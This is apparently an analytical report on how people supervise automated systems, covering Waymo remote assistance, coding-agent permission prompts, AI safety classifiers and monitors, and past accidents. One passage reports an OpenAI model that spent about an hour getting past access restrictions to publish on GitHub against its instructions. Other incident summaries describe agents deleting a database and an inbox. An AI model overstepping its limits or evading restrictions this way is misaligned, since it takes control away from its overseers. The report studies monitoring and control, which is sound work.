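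Something that the averages don't show must have overloaded the agents. If half of the crossings and their questions came in a single hour, and each question took two minutes to answer because the junction was chaotic, the agents would have received 58 questions a minute and could have answered only 35. Many agents would also have been busy with cars in other cities. Only Waymo can say which of these factors mattered most, and it treats the frequency of requests as confidential.

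Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and he called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right about the response, since Waymo suspended its rides nearly six hours after the first traffic lights went dark. But a designer had also decided that cars should wait for confirmation at dark lights, which made the whole fleet depend on the same small group of people.

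### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the regulator that it can now mark a region as having a blackout. The cars there then receive the reason the traffic lights are out and send fewer questions to human operators. This is probably the most useful change, because one person's decision replaces separate questions from hundreds of cars. But it works only for causes that somebody has anticipated. An earthquake or a flood could cause problems for the cars that a blackout marker does not cover.

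The company also set up an alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights. In December, such an alert might have sounded around 5 p.m. and saved up to 55 minutes. An alert based on the dark lights themselves could have come hours earlier.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added. The company also declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. City officials asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, but it would not commit to that at the hearing. The day before, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

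California's regulator reviewed Waymo's plans again when the company asked to expand. San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the blackout. In May the regulator's staff requested details of Waymo's procedures for major disruptions, and in August they approved the expansion. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the staff could consider only whether the passenger safety plan met existing requirements, and that safe operation on public roads is another agency's responsibility. The approval therefore doesn't show that the new arrangements would work in another blackout. A full-scale exercise would be better evidence, and San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to take part in exercises when cities request them.

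The city's records were also incomplete. The city identified 42 separate incidents that day, about one for every 38 of Waymo's long stops, compared with six the Saturday before. Its staff were too busy to write everything down and had no access to the detailed data that Waymo had given the state. Waymo's logs cover every stop but not how each one affected buses or ambulances, and the city's records include those effects only where somebody reported them.

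### A wrong answer in Austin

During the blackout, people answered too slowly. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a person answered a car's query incorrectly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account of the Austin incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in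 total, without a crash.

The car had already done the right thing, and asking a person made the outcome worse. The deferral rule for AI agents applies here too. If the car was more likely than the person to be right about school buses, it should not have asked, or it should have given its own observation more weight.

The NTSB has not said why the agent got it wrong. Distance is an unlikely explanation, since Novi is in the United States and the signal delay from Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds. The question's wording may have contributed, because it combines two facts, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking two separate questions, or having the vehicle stay put by default unless the agent confirmed that the stop arms had folded away, would have been slower but harder to misread.

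The case also shows a limit to a car's ability to reject bad advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. Here the car had asked for a fact because it was unsure, so it had less basis for overruling the answer. Markey's staff cite the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' claims that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. None of the published figures show how often cars reject advice or how often they should have rejected it.

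Texas officials had already reported at least 19 illegal passings in the city since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and in December Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The January incident came after the recall, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March.

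The mistake in the January exchange came to light because the school bus had cameras and the school district reported the footage. In a remote assistance log, the exchange could look like a success, because the car sent a question, a person answered and the car drove on. If a car passes a stopped bus without requesting assistance, the log has no entry.

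## Records of people supervising software agents

A coding agent's records, like a remote assistance log, contain the agent's questions, a person's answers and every interruption. Most of these records belong to the companies that sell the agents, which often have an interest in defending a product decision. The figures also come mainly from programmers at their desks, who can notice trouble more easily than an engineer who is asleep.

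### Permission prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic. Under its original default settings, it asks the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users can tell it to stop asking about a type of command, or turn the prompts off altogether.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's first account of an alternative to these prompts, reported that users accepted 93% of them. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. The company does not explain the increase.

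Both figures cover only the prompts that people still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off, and 62% of users have at some time bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

Research from outside the company suggests why. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed every action in advance, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains. A similar prompt from the file agent would not show the engineer which drawings she was about to lose.

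A user who understands the command still has to decide whether it fits the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that this decision sets coding agents apart from phone apps, which ask for access to a fixed list of things such as the camera. Studies found that even with phone apps, people paid limited attention to the prompts and did not understand them well.

### Careful and careless users can look the same

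A 97% acceptance rate could mean that users barely read the prompts, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. Let d be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, h the share of those that the user does refuse, and f the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway. Then

acceptance rate = 1 − d × h − (1 − d) × f

Three invented users all accept 97% of requests:

| User | Requests that deserve refusal (d) | Bad requests refused (h) | Harmless requests refused (f) |
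|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and judges perfectly | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Clicks "no" at random | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Catches every danger but is fussy | 0.1% | 100% | 2.9% |

To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know which requests were bad. Experts could label a random sample of real requests without seeing what the user decided, which would give estimates of all three quantities. Response times would also help, but only when combined with those labels, because approving a command in one second is sensible if the command is harmless but worrying if it is dangerous.

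Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than individual actions. Perhaps they do, but people also reject plans because they prefer another design, and few have strong preferences about routine actions such as listing the contents of a folder.

The company's better evidence comes from a test in which it planted a request with a known correct answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work in a test environment, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

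This strongly supports the inattentive reading, though the exact rate may not apply to ordinary work because the testers had no files of their own to lose. In another laboratory study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40% of overreaching actions, far fewer than the 86% in Anthropic's test. The decline during a session is also less certain than it looks, because Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, lists the same decline as a hypothesis for others to test.

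### Letting a classifier answer the prompts

Anthropic introduced auto mode in response to approval fatigue, and it became the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, makes most of the user's decisions about which actions to allow or block.

Actions that only read or search files go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them. Everything else goes to the classifier, which compares the action with what the user asked for. It makes a quick decision first, and if that decision is to block, it checks the action again more slowly. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in. If the agent has no way to ask a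 user, the program ends instead.

In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. The full process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history.

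Here too, most alarms are false when danger is rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), about five in six blocked actions would be blocked by mistake. A person would soon stop reading alarms that were wrong this often, but here a false alarm usually just makes the agent try again and doesn't affect the user. The cost rule for alarms therefore allows a much more sensitive threshold than a human reviewer could tolerate.

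The number of blocks is as uninformative as the number of approvals. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause a block in about 10% of sessions with just 26 harmless actions each.

Auto mode did far better than people in the test with planted commands, blocking 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that it improves on constant approvals, but pointed out that it still let 11% through. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. People might read more carefully if they saw only a few prompts a day, but the test didn't try this.

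Evidence from real use is weaker. An AI model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The auto-mode figure would also be lower if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in that mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

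### Do experienced users watch more closely?

A user who has turned off the prompts can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how users' supervision of agents changes with experience. It used records of millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, including a sample of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude.

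The study measures work in turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Long unattended runs like the file agent's were therefore rare, though the longest ones were getting longer.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
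|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, users can turn off approval prompts and still keep control of the agent.

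Users could be paying less attention despite these figures. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings push beginners towards approvals. Users who turn approval prompts off have to interrupt the agent to make an objection they could otherwise have made by refusing a prompt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people object no more often than before, or less often. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

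People interrupted agents for various reasons, and only some of the interruptions involved catching a mistake. In 32% of cases the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person had received enough help to carry on alone.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who no longer take part in the work lose track of it, so they would expect attention to fade. *From Delegation to Action Approval* hypothesizes that developers who watch and interrupt also read approval requests less closely. They could be moving their attention to the agent's output or simply paying less attention overall. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same users on tasks of similar difficulty and count both the harmful steps they stopped in time and the ones they missed, which the interruption rate leaves out.

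Anthropic's interpretation is plausible for people who are at the screen, but much less so for someone who starts an agent and goes to bed.

### How often the agent asks

In one study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Most of its stops were ordinary collaboration, and few resembled an alarm. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%).

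The agent asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Another limitation is that Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping.

Human involvement also appeared to be lower on harder tasks. Among agents built by other companies, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

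### A monitor that pauses the session

A permission prompt covers one action. The file agent could have moved or deleted each drawing for a reason that looked fine on its own, and a supervisor would have needed to review the whole night's work to see that the agent was emptying a current folder.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company had trained to work alone for long periods. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark it was working on had instructions to publish results on the public site GitHub. The model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, then published its results on GitHub. An hour is ample time to intervene if a person or an automated monitor is reading the session.

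OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that checks the session in progress for signs that the model is ignoring a user's constraint or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

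As with automatic pausing of the file agent, the user's own delays no longer count against the time budget. The alert also goes to the person who set the task, who is more likely than a stranger to know whether an action was reasonable, but who also wants the task finished. "Continue" is another approval button, and people may start pressing it out of habit if most alarms are false.

OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether they do, such as the number of alarms, the share that were true, or how often users resumed. It describes the monitor's first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less. Fewer interruptions should help users pay attention, provided the monitor doesn't miss more problems.

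OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. They missed one command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. A safety investigator would probably call that a near miss and grade it by what the command could have done.

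OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time. This is encouraging, but a few weeks without known incidents among a limited group of users can't establish how the monitor would handle a rare emergency.

### Flags for human reviewers

Google DeepMind sends alerts about its coding agents to reviewers. In June 2026 it published a roadmap for controlling the agents it uses internally (Kahn, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, 2026). A prototype monitor examined about a million coding tasks after the agents had acted and passed suspicious findings to people. The company says this work also helped it build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark, so that it can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion as they happen.

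Most of the flagged events came from agents that had misread an instruction or gone too far in pursuing a user's goal, not from hostile intent. The lack of hostile intent doesn't make these events false alarms, since the file agent had none and still needed to be stopped.

Neither Kahn's article nor The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* gives the number of flags, which determines the reviewers' workload. If the monitor flagged one task in 1,000 and each flag took five minutes to check, checking the flags from a million tasks would take about 83 hours. If it flagged one in 100, checking them would take about 833 hours.

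The Decoder lists three measures the company uses to judge its monitoring: how much of the agents' activity it covers, how much misconduct it catches, and how fast it responds. Their effects multiply, so a monitor that covers 90% of activity, catches 80% of the misconduct it covers, and brings a timely response to 70% of what it catches would prevent only about half of the harm. A fourth measure, the positive predictive value, would show whether reviewers can keep trusting the alerts.

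Under the roadmap, reviewers can check low-risk, reversible actions in the logs afterwards, but high-risk actions must be blocked before they take effect. As agents become more capable, the planned responses move from delayed alerts to limits on access and then to shutdown.

In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026), Srikumar and Nguyen compare the people who review monitoring alerts to security analysts, who may receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They add that reviewers need to understand the work the agent is doing. When a bank's agent rejects a customer, for example, the reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. They recommend concentrating monitoring on high-stakes agents, which would also reduce false alarms.

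### When people could not step in

Company records mostly describe routine supervision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. Two of these concern the operator's chance to stop an agent. In the first, the problem was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to act before the harm occurred. In the second, somebody tried to stop the system or hand control to a person, and the attempt failed.

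| | All incidents | System led the work | User took part at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 | 25 |
| Whole collection | 695 | 242 | 453 |

The first kind includes a coding agent that deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another case, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request that looked like routine administration. The export required no approval, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left. Only a check before the action would have helped, as with the 103-second deletion.

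The failed stops are more varied. An Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians to jobs in error while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it would not by itself have recalled those already on the road. But most of the 42 cases involved systems that worked with a user step by step, including chatbots that continued unwanted behaviour after the user objected. Only 17 involved systems that led the work, including Summer Yue's email agent, which had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer.

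Wang and colleagues noticed that the control that finally worked, such as Yue's computer, was often separate from the one people used to give instructions. When a smart speaker in Germany played loud music at 2 a.m. and its owner could not stop it from his phone, the police entered his flat and unplugged it. These cases support giving operators an enforced stop.

The counts can't show how common such failures are. The incidents came from two public collections, built largely from press reports, with 3,754 records in total. Wang and colleagues searched these for product names, an "agentic" tag and words in the titles, then checked 950 candidates against their sources. They also examined 280 of the records the search hadn't selected and found 23 that belonged, which suggests the search missed roughly 230 in all. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots, smart speakers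 and Tesla's Autopilot. Like incident investigations, the collections leave out cases where somebody stopped the agent in time.

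## Accident investigations, 1994 to 2019

The press reports behind those collections rarely explain why nobody could step in. Official investigators can often explain it, because they have flight recorders and server logs and can question the people involved. Their investigations of six failures between 1994 and 2019 show several ways a warning can fail to produce the right action. Only one of the machines, a test car, resembled today's AI systems.

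### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven. While staff tried to steady the plant, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which could not handle so much of it. One of those pipes broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded at 1:23 p.m. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

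In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is about 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood in current process industry standards. Priority labels were little help to the operators because 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms were high priority.

The trouble had started more than four hours earlier. Comparing the liquid entering and leaving the vessel would have shown that it was filling, but the control screens gave no such overview. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the excessive alarms alongside the faulty valve, poor maintenance, a modification nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

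The explosion had so many causes that fewer alarms might not have prevented it. The investigators recommended better alarms, screens that summarise what flows in and out of each part of the plant, and training on when to shut the plant down.

### A dead alarm system in Ohio

The Milford Haven operators had too many alarms, but on 14 August 2003 the operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, received none for about an hour and a half. They relied on a program that, according to IT World Canada, gave visual and audible signals of events on their part of the grid. The program had stalled, and their screens did not show this.

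These times come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the two governments' joint inquiry:

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | The last valid alarm arrives. |
| 2:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly switched off. FirstEnergy's operators have had no alarm about it. |
| 2:41 | The server running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over. |
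| 2:54 | The backup fails too. |
| 3:05 | The first of three high-voltage lines fails after touching a tree. |
| 3:08 | Computer staff finish restarting the servers, but the alarms still don't work. |
| 3:32 | The second line fails. |
| 3:41 | The third line fails. |
| 3:42 | The operators begin to realise that something is wrong with their computers. |
| 4:06 | Another major line fails, and the blackout starts to spread. |
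| 4:13 | The spread is largely over. |

The blackout cut off 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004).

The operators had been paying attention. The Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* recounts that as early as 1:13 p.m., one of them was worried about low voltage and asked power plants for help. They could still call up readings for individual lines, although the screens refreshed slowly after the servers failed. But they had little reason to look, because a silent alarm system normally means that nothing has changed. The 2:32 call could have exposed the fault, but the operators trusted the lack of alarms more than they trusted the caller.

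FirstEnergy's computer staff learned of the server failures from automatic pages. They restarted the servers without checking with the control room that the alarms were working again, and nobody warned the operators who were relying on the computers.

Control room operators had enough time to act, with just over an hour between the first tree contact and the failure at 4:06. The Task Force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators "took no action" that might have contained it, according to a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

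Investigators disagreed about what counted as a cause. According to The Register, the Task Force listed the silent alarm failure among the direct causes. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the decisions of people and organisations and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It was published by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body that set voluntary standards for the grid. The distinction affects the remedy. Engineers needed weeks to find the software fault among millions of lines of code, according to Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*. A procedure for checking that alarms work would cover both this fault and a different one that silenced the alarms in the same way, whereas fixing the software would remove only this fault.

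The Task Force recommended mandatory reliability standards and better training for operators (ACHR News, *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout*, 2004). Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005. Since 2018, the standards have required a separate monitor that alerts grid operators when the alarm processor has failed, much as a regular message shows an engineer that her own monitor is still running.

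### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

During the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot crew believed a false alarm and shot down a friendly aircraft. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire missiles automatically. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, the crew were in Kuwait watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base, and both men on board died.

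The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which named eight groups of contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms.

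The crew also lacked information that might have made them doubt the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. They had no codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

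The Tornado's crew also lacked a warning. The aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the query, had most likely lost power, and some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home without a transponder, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had failed.

American investigators blamed the Tornado's transponder more than the British inquiry did. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure and found that the crew that fired had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed procedures, but considered those procedures a contributory factor.

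### A safeguard that became a trigger

Commanders responded to the first shootdown by putting Patriot launchers on standby, apparently so that somebody could take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this went wrong. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

The computers stayed in automatic mode, so only the launchers' standby setting kept the missiles from firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

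The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten. An order that had meant "prepare" could now also mean "fire", and he could tell which only by remembering a setting on equipment elsewhere. A control that required a separate confirmation before firing would have removed the need to remember, but it would have caused some delay against real missiles.

Hawley (2007) wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the system had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, but in his later account the computer was tracking a missile that did not exist. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the war's friendly-fire incidents.

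American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were enemy missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 82% of the engagements were correct. Although that would be an outstanding positive predictive value for a hospital monitor, each Patriot false alarm could kill people within minutes. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. By the board's estimate, the roughly 60 deployed batteries had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could produce a shootdown.

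The Army had encouraged what Hawley describes as a culture of "trusting the system without question", even though earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Crew training had not covered these results. Hawley traces the accidents to decisions made years earlier by designers, trainers and commanders. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as an example of how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents.

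After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the rule virtually removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule never stopped a unit from intercepting one.

The U.S. Army reported longer-term modifications to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics, and it added similar false tracks to crew training. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

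The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over major actions. Hawley supports better oversight but doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system, because they become less alert and lose track of the situation. He also reports similar mistakes in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. His doubts seem justified when the operator must rely only on the computer's symbol. A crew can sensibly overrule the computer only if they have independent information, such as through a link to headquarters, and time to use it.

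### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, had nearly an hour and a half of warning before it lost a large amount of money. In July 2012 it installed new software on the system that sent its orders to stock markets, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained an old function that the new orders could switch on. Once on, the function kept sending orders even though earlier ones had already been filled.

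At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began sending emails that mentioned the order router and identified an error. A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. According to Advisor.ca, regulators found that Knight had not designed the emails as system alerts, although they offered a chance to fix the problem before trading began. A page to a named engineer at 8:01 would have left 89 minutes to stop the faulty server.

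Knight Capital's faulty trading lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades involving over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff noticed the problem as it happened but did not understand it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. That let the old function run on those servers too, which increased the number of faulty orders. Knight had no adequate procedures for such an emergency. Disconnecting the router first would have given staff time to look for the cause.

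A limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Knight had a tool to monitor its positions, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the tool was not linked to order entry, so orders continued after the firm had passed its own limits. Somebody had to watch the tool, interpret the numbers and tell somebody else to stop trading.

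Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was the first under a rule requiring firms with direct market access to control the risks. The European trading rules described earlier go further by setting a time limit for alerts and requiring a kill function.

### A one-second delay in Tempe

Engineers at Uber wanted their test cars to brake less often for hazards that were not there. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an Uber employee behind the wheel, when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She died. The NTSB published its full findings in 2019, including this sequence:

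| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car begins to slow, and an alarm sounds. |
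| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Her alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, while drivers in takeover studies needed an average of 2.72 seconds to begin to respond.

Removing the delay would have left the earlier mistakes in place. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's previous positions, which made it harder to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It could not classify someone as a pedestrian if they crossed the road away from a marked crossing. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually and relied on the operator. Uber also disabled the car manufacturer's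 emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

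The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. But research on the out-of-the-loop problem suggests that Uber should have expected operators to look away. Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. Before resuming, it removed the delay, allowed the software to brake harder, turned the manufacturer's braking system back on, put a second employee in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

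### One faulty sensor, several alarms

In each of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a single faulty sensor reading set off several cockpit alarms and an automatic system. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Each aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but Boeing's MCAS software used only one at a time. If the angle was too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It could do this for nearly ten seconds at a time. If the pilots used a switch to bring the nose back up, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it. On Lion Air's flight it activated more than 20 times.

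Besides causing the stabiliser to move, the false reading made the captain's control column shake, warning that the aircraft was about to lose lift. It also produced messages that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Each alarm indicated a possible problem with its own checklist, but none identified the faulty sensor as the source. Boeing had intended to provide a message when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

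Pilots could stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser by switching off the electric motor that drove it. The procedure for this was called "runaway stabilizer", which suggested continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts. The Ethiopian crew switched the motor off but then could not turn the stabiliser back by hand, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

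In September 2019, the NTSB criticised Boeing's safety assessment for assuming that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and counter it immediately. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but left out the sensor failure that could cause it, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms that the failure would trigger. The US House transport committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a response within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

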